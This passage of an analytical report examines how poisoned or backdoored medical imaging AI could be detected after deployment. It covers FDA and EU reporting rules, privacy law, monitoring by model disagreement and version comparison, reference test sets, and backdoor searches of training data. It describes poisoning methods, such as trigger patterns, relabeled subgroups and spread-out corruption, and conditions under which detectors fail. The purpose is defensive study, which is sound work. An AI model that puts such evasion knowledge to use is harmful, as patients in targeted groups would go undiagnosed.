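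Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, describe problems in an overlapping set of 691 devices. Companies had recalled 40 of them a total of 113 times, and three-quarters of the recalls involved software. The examples include flipped images, lost data, a weak battery and lubricating grease that left marks on head scans. The example most like the failure of a poisoned model is a device recalled because its low sensitivity delayed diagnosis and treatment. The paper does not report that any device in these examples worked worse for a particular group of patients.

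Recalls don't always depend on public reports. Ren and colleagues found no report in either database for 22 of the 43 recalled devices in their data. The companies may have found these faults themselves, and some reports may exist under names the search didn't match.

Most existing reports come from very few products. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) identified 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 linked to a set of 823 AI devices. A system that identifies microbes and a blood-glucose app account for 594 of them. The paper also states that fewer than five devices account for more than 98 per cent of the reports, but the four largest product categories in its table make up only 82 per cent. Many of the reports about the glucose app concerned user error, such as using an expired test strip.

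About a third of the 943 reports omit the date of the event, and all omit its location. Without the date, nobody can calculate how long a problem lasted before someone reported it. The FDA's form for manufacturers has spaces for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity and race, and for the device's model, lot and serial numbers. A complete report could therefore identify the patient's group and perhaps the software version. None of the three studies counted how many reports include this information.

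Even complete reports would be a poor way to find a subgroup-targeted failure. If a model's stated sensitivity is 90 per cent, doctors should expect it to miss one cancer in ten, so a single missed cancer does not indicate a malfunction. Babic and colleagues make the same point with a model that gives each of 100 patients an 80 per cent chance of disease when only 30 of them have it. This fault can be seen only by looking at the patients as a group. Doctors do sometimes report individual errors. In 2019, a heart analysis cleared a patient who later had severe chest pain, and a scan showed that the result was wrong. The company traced the error to a human analyst.

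MAUDE also doesn't record how many times hospitals used each device, so analysts can't calculate a failure rate from its reports. By contrast, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, companies that test self-driving cars in California must report every collision, and the state also has figures for the miles the cars drive. Analysts can therefore calculate a collision rate. To calculate a clinical model's error rate for each patient group, they would need to know how many patients in that group it had assessed and how many errors it had made on them.

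Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA an update every three months. The update would list significant changes to the training data or the conditions of use, and could include performance in different demographic groups. The record of training data changes may be the most useful part for investigating poisoning, because it would give investigators a date to start from.

### What the law requires after deployment

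In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would likely cause either if they happened again. They normally have 30 days, or five when the danger requires urgent action. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but can choose whether to report malfunctions. These rules apply to devices on the market, but half of the hospitals that use predictive AI have models they developed themselves, and errors in those may never be reported to the FDA.

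The FDA can require further studies of some devices after release. But 97 per cent of the devices in Lin and colleagues' sample came through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one. This route has fewer surveillance requirements than the one for the riskiest devices. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI devices that recommends analysing performance by subgroup and monitoring it after release, and lists data poisoning among the security threats. Such guidance doesn't bind companies. In October 2026, Taylor reported that the agency planned to prioritise guidance on AI the following year, which suggests the draft was still not final.

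The European Union's Medical Device Regulation goes further by requiring manufacturers to keep a surveillance plan, collect clinical data after release unless they can justify not doing so, and report serious incidents within 15 days. They must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents that could affect the balance of benefit and risk. Because the rise is measured against the frequency the manufacturer foresaw, this requirement could in principle reveal a model that was faulty from its first day. But the manufacturer has to learn of the incidents first, and nothing requires it to count them separately for each patient group. Great Britain adopted similar rules in June 2025, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's.

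The EU's AI Act adds duties that are more directly relevant to poisoning. Developers of high-risk systems, which include most diagnostic AI, must build in automatic logging and analyse performance throughout the system's life. Their technical documentation must describe the system's accuracy for the specific groups of people it is meant to be used on. Hospitals must monitor the system and keep its logs.

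These high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Under the Act, they were originally due to start in August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028, and a month later it proposed removing medical devices from the Act's direct high-risk requirements.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Error rates by patient group after release | Linking outputs to patients' outcomes | Testing for poisoning |
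| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **US device rules** | In force | No general requirement | No general requirement | Plans for software vulnerabilities, but no set test for poisoned training data |
| **EU Medical Device Regulation** | In force | No; periodic reports describe the population using the device | Clinical follow-up, but not for each output | General IT security only |
| **EU AI Act** | Not yet applicable to medical devices | No; accuracy for specific groups goes in the documentation | No | Measures against data poisoning "where appropriate" |
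| **Great Britain's surveillance rules** | In force since June 2025 | No | No | No specific test |

Article 15 of the AI Act requires developers to take appropriate measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, but it doesn't prescribe a test. Abtahi and colleagues are therefore right only in a narrow sense when they write that the Act lacks specific requirements for adversarial testing of medical devices. A developer could comply with Article 15 by controlling who may change the training data, without checking whether the finished model fails one group.

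### Does privacy law protect attackers?

Abtahi and colleagues argue that the US health privacy law, HIPAA, and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, create blind spots that attackers can exploit. In their most detailed example, 200 to 500 people pose as patients and give scripted histories. An analyst would have to compare visits across many patients to notice the pattern. The researchers say that both laws restrict such comparisons without consent or a clear legal basis, and that the evidence needed to justify the analysis could come only from the analysis itself.

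In the same passage, however, the researchers acknowledge that both laws allow hospitals to process data for healthcare operations and legitimate security purposes. A hospital would have to set up a formal monitoring protocol, document its reasons and avoid discriminating against patients, which they call "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers". Their main claim is therefore that most institutions avoid large-scale searches of identifiable records because of the compliance risk. This is plausible, but they don't measure how much it delays detection.

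The argument is even weaker for outcome monitoring, which a hospital can do with its own patients' records. HIPAA's definition of healthcare operations explicitly includes quality assessment and outcome evaluation. Abtahi and colleagues also cite the GDPR's limits on automated decisions, but measuring a group's miss rate doesn't involve a decision about any individual patient.

Large-scale analysis is possible under these laws, as programmes such as hospital death monitoring in England, the Danish health registers and the FDA's Sentinel network show. But these programmes have public backing and legal support that a single hospital might lack, so a hospital might still find the paperwork difficult.

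Privacy rules make it harder for hospitals to pool results for small groups. If a hospital reports two missed cancers among patients of one ethnicity, a local reader might be able to identify them. Data holders often suppress such small counts, which removes information about the groups that would benefit most from pooling. Hospitals also need permission or a legal basis to learn that a patient they cleared was later diagnosed with cancer elsewhere. Because the GDPR gives ethnicity special protection, some European hospitals may prefer not to record it. The AI Act will let developers use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions.

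The researchers extend their argument to the European Health Data Space, a planned network for sharing health data on about 450 million people in 27 countries. They project that privacy protections could delay detection there by 12 to 24 months, but they don't show how they reached this estimate. They also suggest that comparisons between countries could reveal attacks sooner, so it isn't clear that the network would lengthen the delay.

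The hospital survey is further evidence that privacy law isn't the main obstacle. Hospitals don't need outside data to check their own models for bias, yet at a fifth of the hospitals using predictive AI, the respondent didn't know whether anyone had checked.

### The gaps that remain

Hospitals often lack a baseline for each patient group when they buy a model. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 validation studies of 252 radiology products. Only 77 gave both the number of patients and the model's results for any group defined by age, sex or race, and eight did so for race or ethnicity. Manufacturer-funded studies were no better or worse than the others, and recent studies were not significantly better than older ones.

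Walston and colleagues also calculated how badly a group could fare without contradicting the published average. If S is the overall sensitivity and x is the group's share of the patients, the lowest possible sensitivity for the group is:

S_min = 1 − (1 − S) ÷ x

Across 27 studies of one chest X-ray product, average sensitivity was 84 per cent, and about 47 per cent of patients were women. Sensitivity in women could have been as low as 66 per cent if the product had found every case in men. For a group making up 14 per cent of patients, it could have been zero. These are lower limits, not estimates, but a buyer who has only the average can't rule them out. Strictly, the calculation should use each group's share of patients with the disease, but many studies don't report it.

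The FDA's public summaries have the same weakness, though they are improving. Lin and colleagues found demographic details of the study population for only 31 of 691 devices. Summaries for 19 per cent of the devices cleared since 2021 included some analysis of performance by sex, age, race or another characteristic, compared with under 3 per cent for earlier devices.

Hospitals also need stored outputs to trace a missed cancer back to the model, but the survey didn't ask whether they keep them. The AI Act will require hospitals to keep logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for lung cancer. In the Leeds study, half of the patients with a negative X-ray waited more than 204 days for their diagnosis, so a hospital that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the record for most of them. Medical record laws may require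 hospitals to keep the final report for longer, but it might not include the model's score or version.

Few manufacturers have published evidence that they have ever linked a model's outputs to patients' outcomes. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* is based on public registries, so it may miss studies that companies did not disclose. A company that has never followed patients has no established way to collect patients' later diagnoses from hospitals.

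Pooling results from different hospitals should be easier for AI than for many other products because so many hospitals share a supplier. Eighty per cent of the hospitals that use predictive AI have models from the company that supplies their health record system. Such a company could combine results from hundreds of hospitals, but no general rule in the United States requires hospitals to send it their patients' outcomes. The EU's AI Act will require developers to analyse performance data, including any that hospitals provide, but it will not require hospitals to provide outcomes for every patient.

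Finally, someone has to count the diagnoses the model misses in each group. Only 3 per cent of hospitals using predictive AI named no person or committee accountable for evaluating models. Two-thirds had a special committee for predictive AI, and 58 per cent named three or more accountable parties. But a committee can be accountable for evaluation without anyone being assigned to match outputs to diagnoses each week, and when several parties are responsible, each may assume that another is doing it. Chang and colleagues compare the arrangement to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors all check the models. That works because each has a defined task. A hospital could do the same by naming the person who calculates each group's miss rate and the person who can switch the model off.

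## Signals that do not wait for patient outcomes

A missed lung cancer can take months or years to surface, so even a well-staffed monitoring team learns of it late. Other signs of a faulty model are available on the day it reads a scan, or before it reads any. A hospital can compare the model's readings with those of other models, earlier versions and radiologists, and can test it on cases with known diagnoses. A developer can also search the training data. Most of these checks also avoid the distortion that arises when doctors act on a model's warnings.

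### Disagreement between independently built models

If a poisoned model misses a cancer that a sound model would find, a second model trained on different data should detect it, and their disagreement would be visible within minutes.

Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, tested this kind of monitor on an FDA-cleared tool for detecting bleeding in the brain. They trained five networks on 18,370 CT scans from a public dataset to do the same task. They then ran the networks and the commercial tool on 2,919 scans from their own institution and counted how many of the five agreed with the tool on each scan.

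The paper's counts imply that the tool missed 532 of 1,315 bleeds. At least one network disagreed with the tool on 415 of these (78 per cent), and all five networks also missed the other 117. But at least one network also disagreed on 697 of the 1,544 scans the tool correctly cleared. A hospital that re-read every cleared scan on which any network disagreed would therefore re-read more than half of all cleared scans.

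The researchers therefore issued a warning about a cleared scan only when all five networks disagreed with the tool. When 5 per cent of patients had a bleed, acting on these warnings improved accuracy by only 0.41 per cent, with a false-alarm rate of 1.4 per cent. Cancer is rarer than that in screening, so the balance between improved accuracy and false alarms could be worse.

The mistakes all six models shared mostly involved tiny bleeds or features that closely resembled them. Poisoning would also cause a model to miss obvious cancers, which a sound model finds easily, so a monitor like this might work better against poisoning than against ordinary errors. The monitor would fail if its networks had been trained on the same corrupted data. Fang and colleagues could not tell whether the commercial tool's developer had used the same public dataset they did.

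Abtahi and colleagues propose a broader version of the idea, called MEDLEY, as a defence against poisoning. *Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY A Multi-Model Approach Harnessing Bias in Medical AI* (Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane, 2025) had introduced it as an aid to diagnosis. Several different models assess the same patient, a second layer compares their answers and relates them to each model's known biases, and the clinician sees both the majority and minority views. The demonstration used invented cases and more than 30 language models. Across 12 of these cases, agreement ranged from 48 per cent for a type of dementia to 95 per cent for sarcoidosis. These results show that the models disagree, but do not establish that disagreement would reveal a planted fault.

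To detect poisoning, a hospital would first record how often its models normally disagree, then look for a sudden rise in disagreement in one patient group. A model poisoned before release would disagree with the others from its first day, so that disagreement would become part of the baseline. Abtahi and colleagues label all their proposed configurations "unvalidated" and list the computing requirements, the number of alerts and the false-alarm rate as open questions.

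Counting disagreements is a weak test even when the baseline is sound. Abtahi and colleagues put normal disagreement between expert radiologists at 3 to 5 per cent of cases. Suppose two models disagree on 4 per cent of scans in the lung cancer example. The 5 per cent subgroup has 5,000 scans a year, so the models would disagree on 200 of them. Poisoning causes ten extra missed cancers a year, and even if the second model finds all ten, the total rises only to 210. By the earlier formula, detecting that rise would take about 60,000 scans, or 12 years.

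Having a radiologist read the 210 disputed scans works much better. They could confirm most of the extra misses within days, if the cancers were visible. The hospital could then detect the fault after roughly five months of counting, without the 204-day lag. It would also need far fewer readings than the 2,500 that a random sample of cleared scans required.

Abtahi and colleagues argue that a second model is unlikely to share the first one's weakness if it differs in architecture, training methods and data. A different architecture alone wouldn't be enough, since the labels that Kulkarni and colleagues corrupted caused similar age-related faults in three network designs. Two products built on the same poisoned foundation model could also give the same wrong answer.

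### Comparing a new version with the old one

When a vendor updates a model, the hospital can run the old and new versions on the same stored scans and list the cases where they differ. In *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026) used this design to compare the initial and current versions of a brain-bleed detector on 2,960 head scans. About 310 of the scans (10.5 per cent) showed a bleed, so a subgroup with 5 per cent of those would have only 15 or 16.

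In the lung cancer example, the subgroup had 50 cancers last year, and a poisoned new version would miss about ten that the previous version found. If the two versions were equally good, each changed result would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, and the chance of ten losses and no gains would be about one in a thousand. Real updates usually produce both gains and losses, which weakens the evidence, but the hospital could still run this test before using the new version on any patient.

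The stored cases favour the old version, because the hospital is more likely to have confirmed the cancers that the old version flagged. A sound update may therefore appear to miss more cancers in every group than the old version did. The hospital should look for a group where the increase is much larger than in the others.

This method can't detect a fault that both versions share. Abtahi and colleagues suggest comparing the current model with its two predecessors and with other vendors' models. They see a sign of legitimate change when the vendors' current models agree with one another but differ from older versions, and they suspect a targeted fault when one vendor's model differs from the rest. This rule would misclassify an attack as a legitimate change if all the vendors had recently trained on the same poisoned dataset.

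### A fixed set of verified cases

A reference test set is a collection of scans with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy or long follow-up. The hospital runs each version of the model on the set and calculates sensitivity for each group. The set can include far more patients from small groups than the hospital normally sees. In the worked example, one hospital network would take almost five years to collect the 48 cancers needed from a group that makes up 1 per cent of patients. Several hospitals could pool those cases from their archives.

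Covering twenty separate groups at that rate would require 960 cancers, though fewer in practice because one patient can belong to several groups. Detecting a smaller fault would require a larger set.

The diagnoses must be independent of the developer's training labels. The hospital should also withhold the scans from the vendor, who could otherwise train on them, and restrict who can edit the set.

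Repeating the test will normally give the same result if neither the model nor the software around it has changed. The test is therefore most useful after an update, although running it monthly could reveal an unannounced change. The test would miss a backdoor if no scan in the set contained the trigger. Including scans from every make of scanner would help detect triggers that come from the equipment, but not a pattern known only to the attacker. An old set would also be a poor test of how the model handles patients or equipment that arrived later.

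### When radiologists disagree with the model

Radiologists usually report a scan within hours or days, so their reports can serve as a quick check on the model. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, found that comparing AI results with reports by hand was fairly common, although ten participants were not monitoring AI at the time.

*A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025) automated the comparison to check a commercial bleed detector. The researchers used nine language models to identify which reports on 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals described a bleed. Two radiologists reviewed 1,726 of the reports, mainly those that conflicted with the detector, and found 14 per cent too ambiguous or incomplete to classify. On the remaining reports, which were harder than average,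 the best language model identified 85 per cent of the bleeds. Some of the models misclassified scalp swelling as bleeding inside the skull. If one hospital's reports are harder to interpret, the detector could appear faulty for a group that mostly uses that hospital.

Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy (2026), in *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, compared disagreement between patient groups. They studied 650 scans read by a deployed tool that finds and measures lung nodules, the small spots that can be early cancers. The tool differed from the radiologist's report in some respect on 84 per cent of the scans, and on 52 per cent the difference concerned a nodule that could affect the patient's care. A senior radiologist sided with the original report in all but two of the disputed cases. (The 52 per cent may be too high, since the published examples include missed nodules of 2 and 4 millimetres,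 below the paper's usual threshold of 6.)

Disagreement did not differ significantly between men and women, or between patients under 60 and older ones, but the researchers did no power analysis. With two equal groups of 325, such a study could reliably detect only a difference of about 11 percentage points or more in the rate of more serious disagreements. For a group making up 5 per cent of patients, it could detect only a difference of about 25 points or more. Poisoning that made the model miss a fifth of one group's cancers would change its result on only 0.2 per cent of that group's scans, too few to show up in a comparison of disagreement rates. The hospital would again have to examine the disputed cases and count confirmed misses.

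A small group can be easier to study when disease is common in it. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested a tool on children with brittle bones. When five or more radiologists contradicted the tool, they were right in 76 of 86 cases. Most of the tool's errors in those cases were missed fractures. A hospital couldn't routinely ask that many radiologists to read each image, but it could ask a panel to read a sample from a group it was worried about.

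The greater danger is that radiologists will follow the model's mistakes, leaving no disagreement to count. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

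More encouragingly, in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion when it came from AI than from a person, and the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high. Both studies used special sets of mammograms, so neither shows how often radiologists would correct a poisoned model in daily work.

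Radiologists' agreement with an AI can also change as they gain experience with it. Luis and colleagues asked four radiologists at one NHS trust to accept or reject AI results over ten sessions, and the fitted acceptance rate rose from about 70 to 83 per cent. At the other trust in the study, it stayed flat. Without verified diagnoses, the researchers couldn't tell whether the first group had become too trusting or had learned when the AI was reliable. A hospital can avoid this ambiguity by having radiologists record their opinion on a sample of scans before they see the AI's result.

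### Searching the training data and the network

Developers can search for poisoned examples before they release a model, and a successful search would reduce the detection delay to zero. Two common methods use a network's activations, the internal numbers it computes for each image. Spectral signature analysis takes all the images with the same label, finds the direction in which their activations vary most, and scores each image by how far it lies along that direction. Activation clustering divides the same images into two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspicious.

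In September 2026, *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* reported a test of both methods, separately and combined. The researcher added a small white square to some training images and changed their labels, poisoning 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the dataset. One of the two datasets contained chest X-rays reduced to 28 by 28 pixels, and the other ordinary small photographs. The table gives the AUROC for separating poisoned images from clean ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

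| Images poisoned | X-rays, spectral only | X-rays, combined | Photographs, spectral only | Photographs, combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.986 | 1.000 | 0.934 | 0.968 |
| 5% | 0.940 | 0.999 | 0.811 | 0.963 |
| 10% | 0.894 | 0.996 | 0.545 | 0.545 |

On the X-rays, clustering alone found more than 99 per cent of the poisoned images at every poisoning rate. On the photographs, it found none when 10 per cent of the dataset was poisoned, although the backdoor worked 97 per cent of the time. The likely reason is a rule that prevents false alarms by flagging the smaller cluster only if it contains at most 35 per cent of the images with that label. The photographs had ten equally common labels, so relabeling a tenth of the dataset doubled the size of one class and left half of it poisoned, which is above the rule's limit. The study doesn't explain why the spectral method also failed.

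Poisoning more X-rays thus made the backdoor harder to find. This is an unusual weakness, but an attacker is more likely to poison very few. The lowest rate tested was 1 per cent, or about 47 X-rays, whereas the lung cancer case involves 0.025 per cent. The white square used as the trigger is also much more conspicuous than a faint pattern.

Corrupted labels without a trigger may be even harder to detect. Jagielski and colleagues showed that both methods can fail against attacks on subpopulations. If a network has learned to treat sick women's X-rays as healthy, those images may not stand out from the healthy ones.

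A defence that stops one simple backdoor may not stop other attacks. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (2025) reviewed 183 backdoor defences and tested 15 of them against five attacks. It warns that defences can look highly effective on simple benchmarks and still fail under realistic conditions. Hospitals also can't run these searches on most commercial products, because the searches require the training data and access to the network's internal activations.

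### Finding the cause after an alarm

Many alarms will have ordinary causes. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology algorithms it developed. Weekly use of two of them fell to zero. In one case, someone had changed the scans' description, so the software no longer sent them to the algorithm. In the other, a change to the technical systems had broken the connection. Use of a third algorithm rose suddenly because a new user was opening the wrong results. These alarms concerned usage, not diagnostic accuracy. Staff found the causes by tracing the data and talking to the people involved.

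The causes of a gap between patient groups are harder to separate. Abtahi and colleagues consider attribution nearly impossible in their transplant scenario, because an unfair pattern could come from poisoned records, the model's design or past allocation decisions. Four checks can narrow the possibilities:

| Cause | Did the gap begin with a model version? | Does it persist when the same verified cases are rerun? | Does it follow one source of training data? | Does retraining without that source remove it? |
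| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Poisoning** | Yes, possibly the first | Yes | Often | Yes, if it supplied all the corrupted data |
| **Biased data** | Yes, possibly the first | Yes | Sometimes, but often widespread | Only if the bias was local |
| **Drift** | No, it began with a change in patients, equipment or practice | Not on cases from before the change | No | No |
| **Unequal care** | Usually not | No, if the model itself is sound | No | No |

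The date a gap began is the easiest thing to check if the hospital has recorded which model version processed each scan. A gap that appears on the day of an update suggests that the update caused it, unless a new scanner or referral policy arrived that week. If the gap has existed since the model was first used, the date can't show whether poisoning or biased data caused it.

The hospital should then rerun verified cases through the suspect model, an earlier version and an unrelated model. If only the suspect model misses the group's cancers, the fault is in that model. If it reads older scans well but fails on recent ones, drift is more likely. Dolin and colleagues would test separately whether the patients and images have changed and whether the relationship between those inputs and the diagnosis has changed. A model that was faulty from the start could pass both tests.

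If the model finds cancers equally well in every group but one group still has worse outcomes, the cause may be slower follow-up or poorer treatment. Unequal care can also affect a model through its training data. If doctors test one group less, its records will contain fewer diagnoses, and a model may underestimate that group's needs, as the cost-based risk score did. In *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) examined whether Black and White emergency patients received different tests. They matched patients by age, sex, main complaint and urgency to make differences in testing less likely to reflect differences in illness.

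Rerunning cases requires stored data. Luis and colleagues' monitoring platform kept its raw data for 30 days, and they extracted the data from one of their two sites too late to analyse the model's outputs there.

Usually only the developer can carry out the last two checks. For each hospital, it can train a model without that hospital's data and see which omission closes the gap. Results vary between training runs, so it should train several models for each hospital left out. It should also compare them with models trained without an equal amount of randomly chosen data.

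The result can still mislead. If one hospital supplies most of the scans from the affected group, removing its data could make the model worse for that group even if another hospital supplied the corrupted labels. Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean examples could strengthen a backdoor, so removing clean data might weaken one and lead the developer to blame the wrong hospital. If an attacker spread the corrupted examples among several sources, removing any one source might change little.

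Independent experts should therefore re-read a sample of the suspect scans and compare their diagnoses with the training labels. Even a clear pattern of wrong labels wouldn't prove an attack, because a badly trained annotator could produce the same pattern. Establishing intent would require access logs, edit history or a confession.

### Whether to withdraw the model before finding the cause

The case for acting immediately is that patients remain at risk during the investigation. In the lung cancer example, the fault causes ten extra missed cancers a year, or about one every five weeks. If ten networks of the same size use the model, the fault causes about two a week. A developer might need months to retrain the model without each source in turn, and the model is failing these patients whichever source caused the fault.

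But withdrawing the model can also cause harm. Suppose radiologists working without it would find 85 per cent of cancers. They would miss seven or eight fewer cancers a year in the subgroup, but nearly 50 more among everyone else, for whom the model finds 90 per cent. If the real cause were slow follow-up, withdrawal would not even help the subgroup. Hospitals therefore need to know whether the model is at fault before they withdraw it. They can often find out in days by rerunning verified cases.

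A hospital that has confirmed the fault can act without knowing whether anyone tampered with the model. It can immediately have radiologists read the affected group's scans without the model and keep using the model for other patients. This works only if staff can identify the group. They can't if the fault depends on a hidden trigger, so the hospital would then have to replace the model or have a radiologist check every scan the model clears.

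Suspicion of poisoning also strengthens the case for full withdrawal, because an attacker who planted one fault may have planted others. With drift, the hospital might safely keep using the model on the equipment or patients for which it still performs well. The cause also affects what can replace the model. An earlier version may work if a recent update introduced the fault, but it could contain the same fault if both versions learned from the same corrupted data. The hospital should therefore test the earlier version on verified cases from the affected group before switching back.
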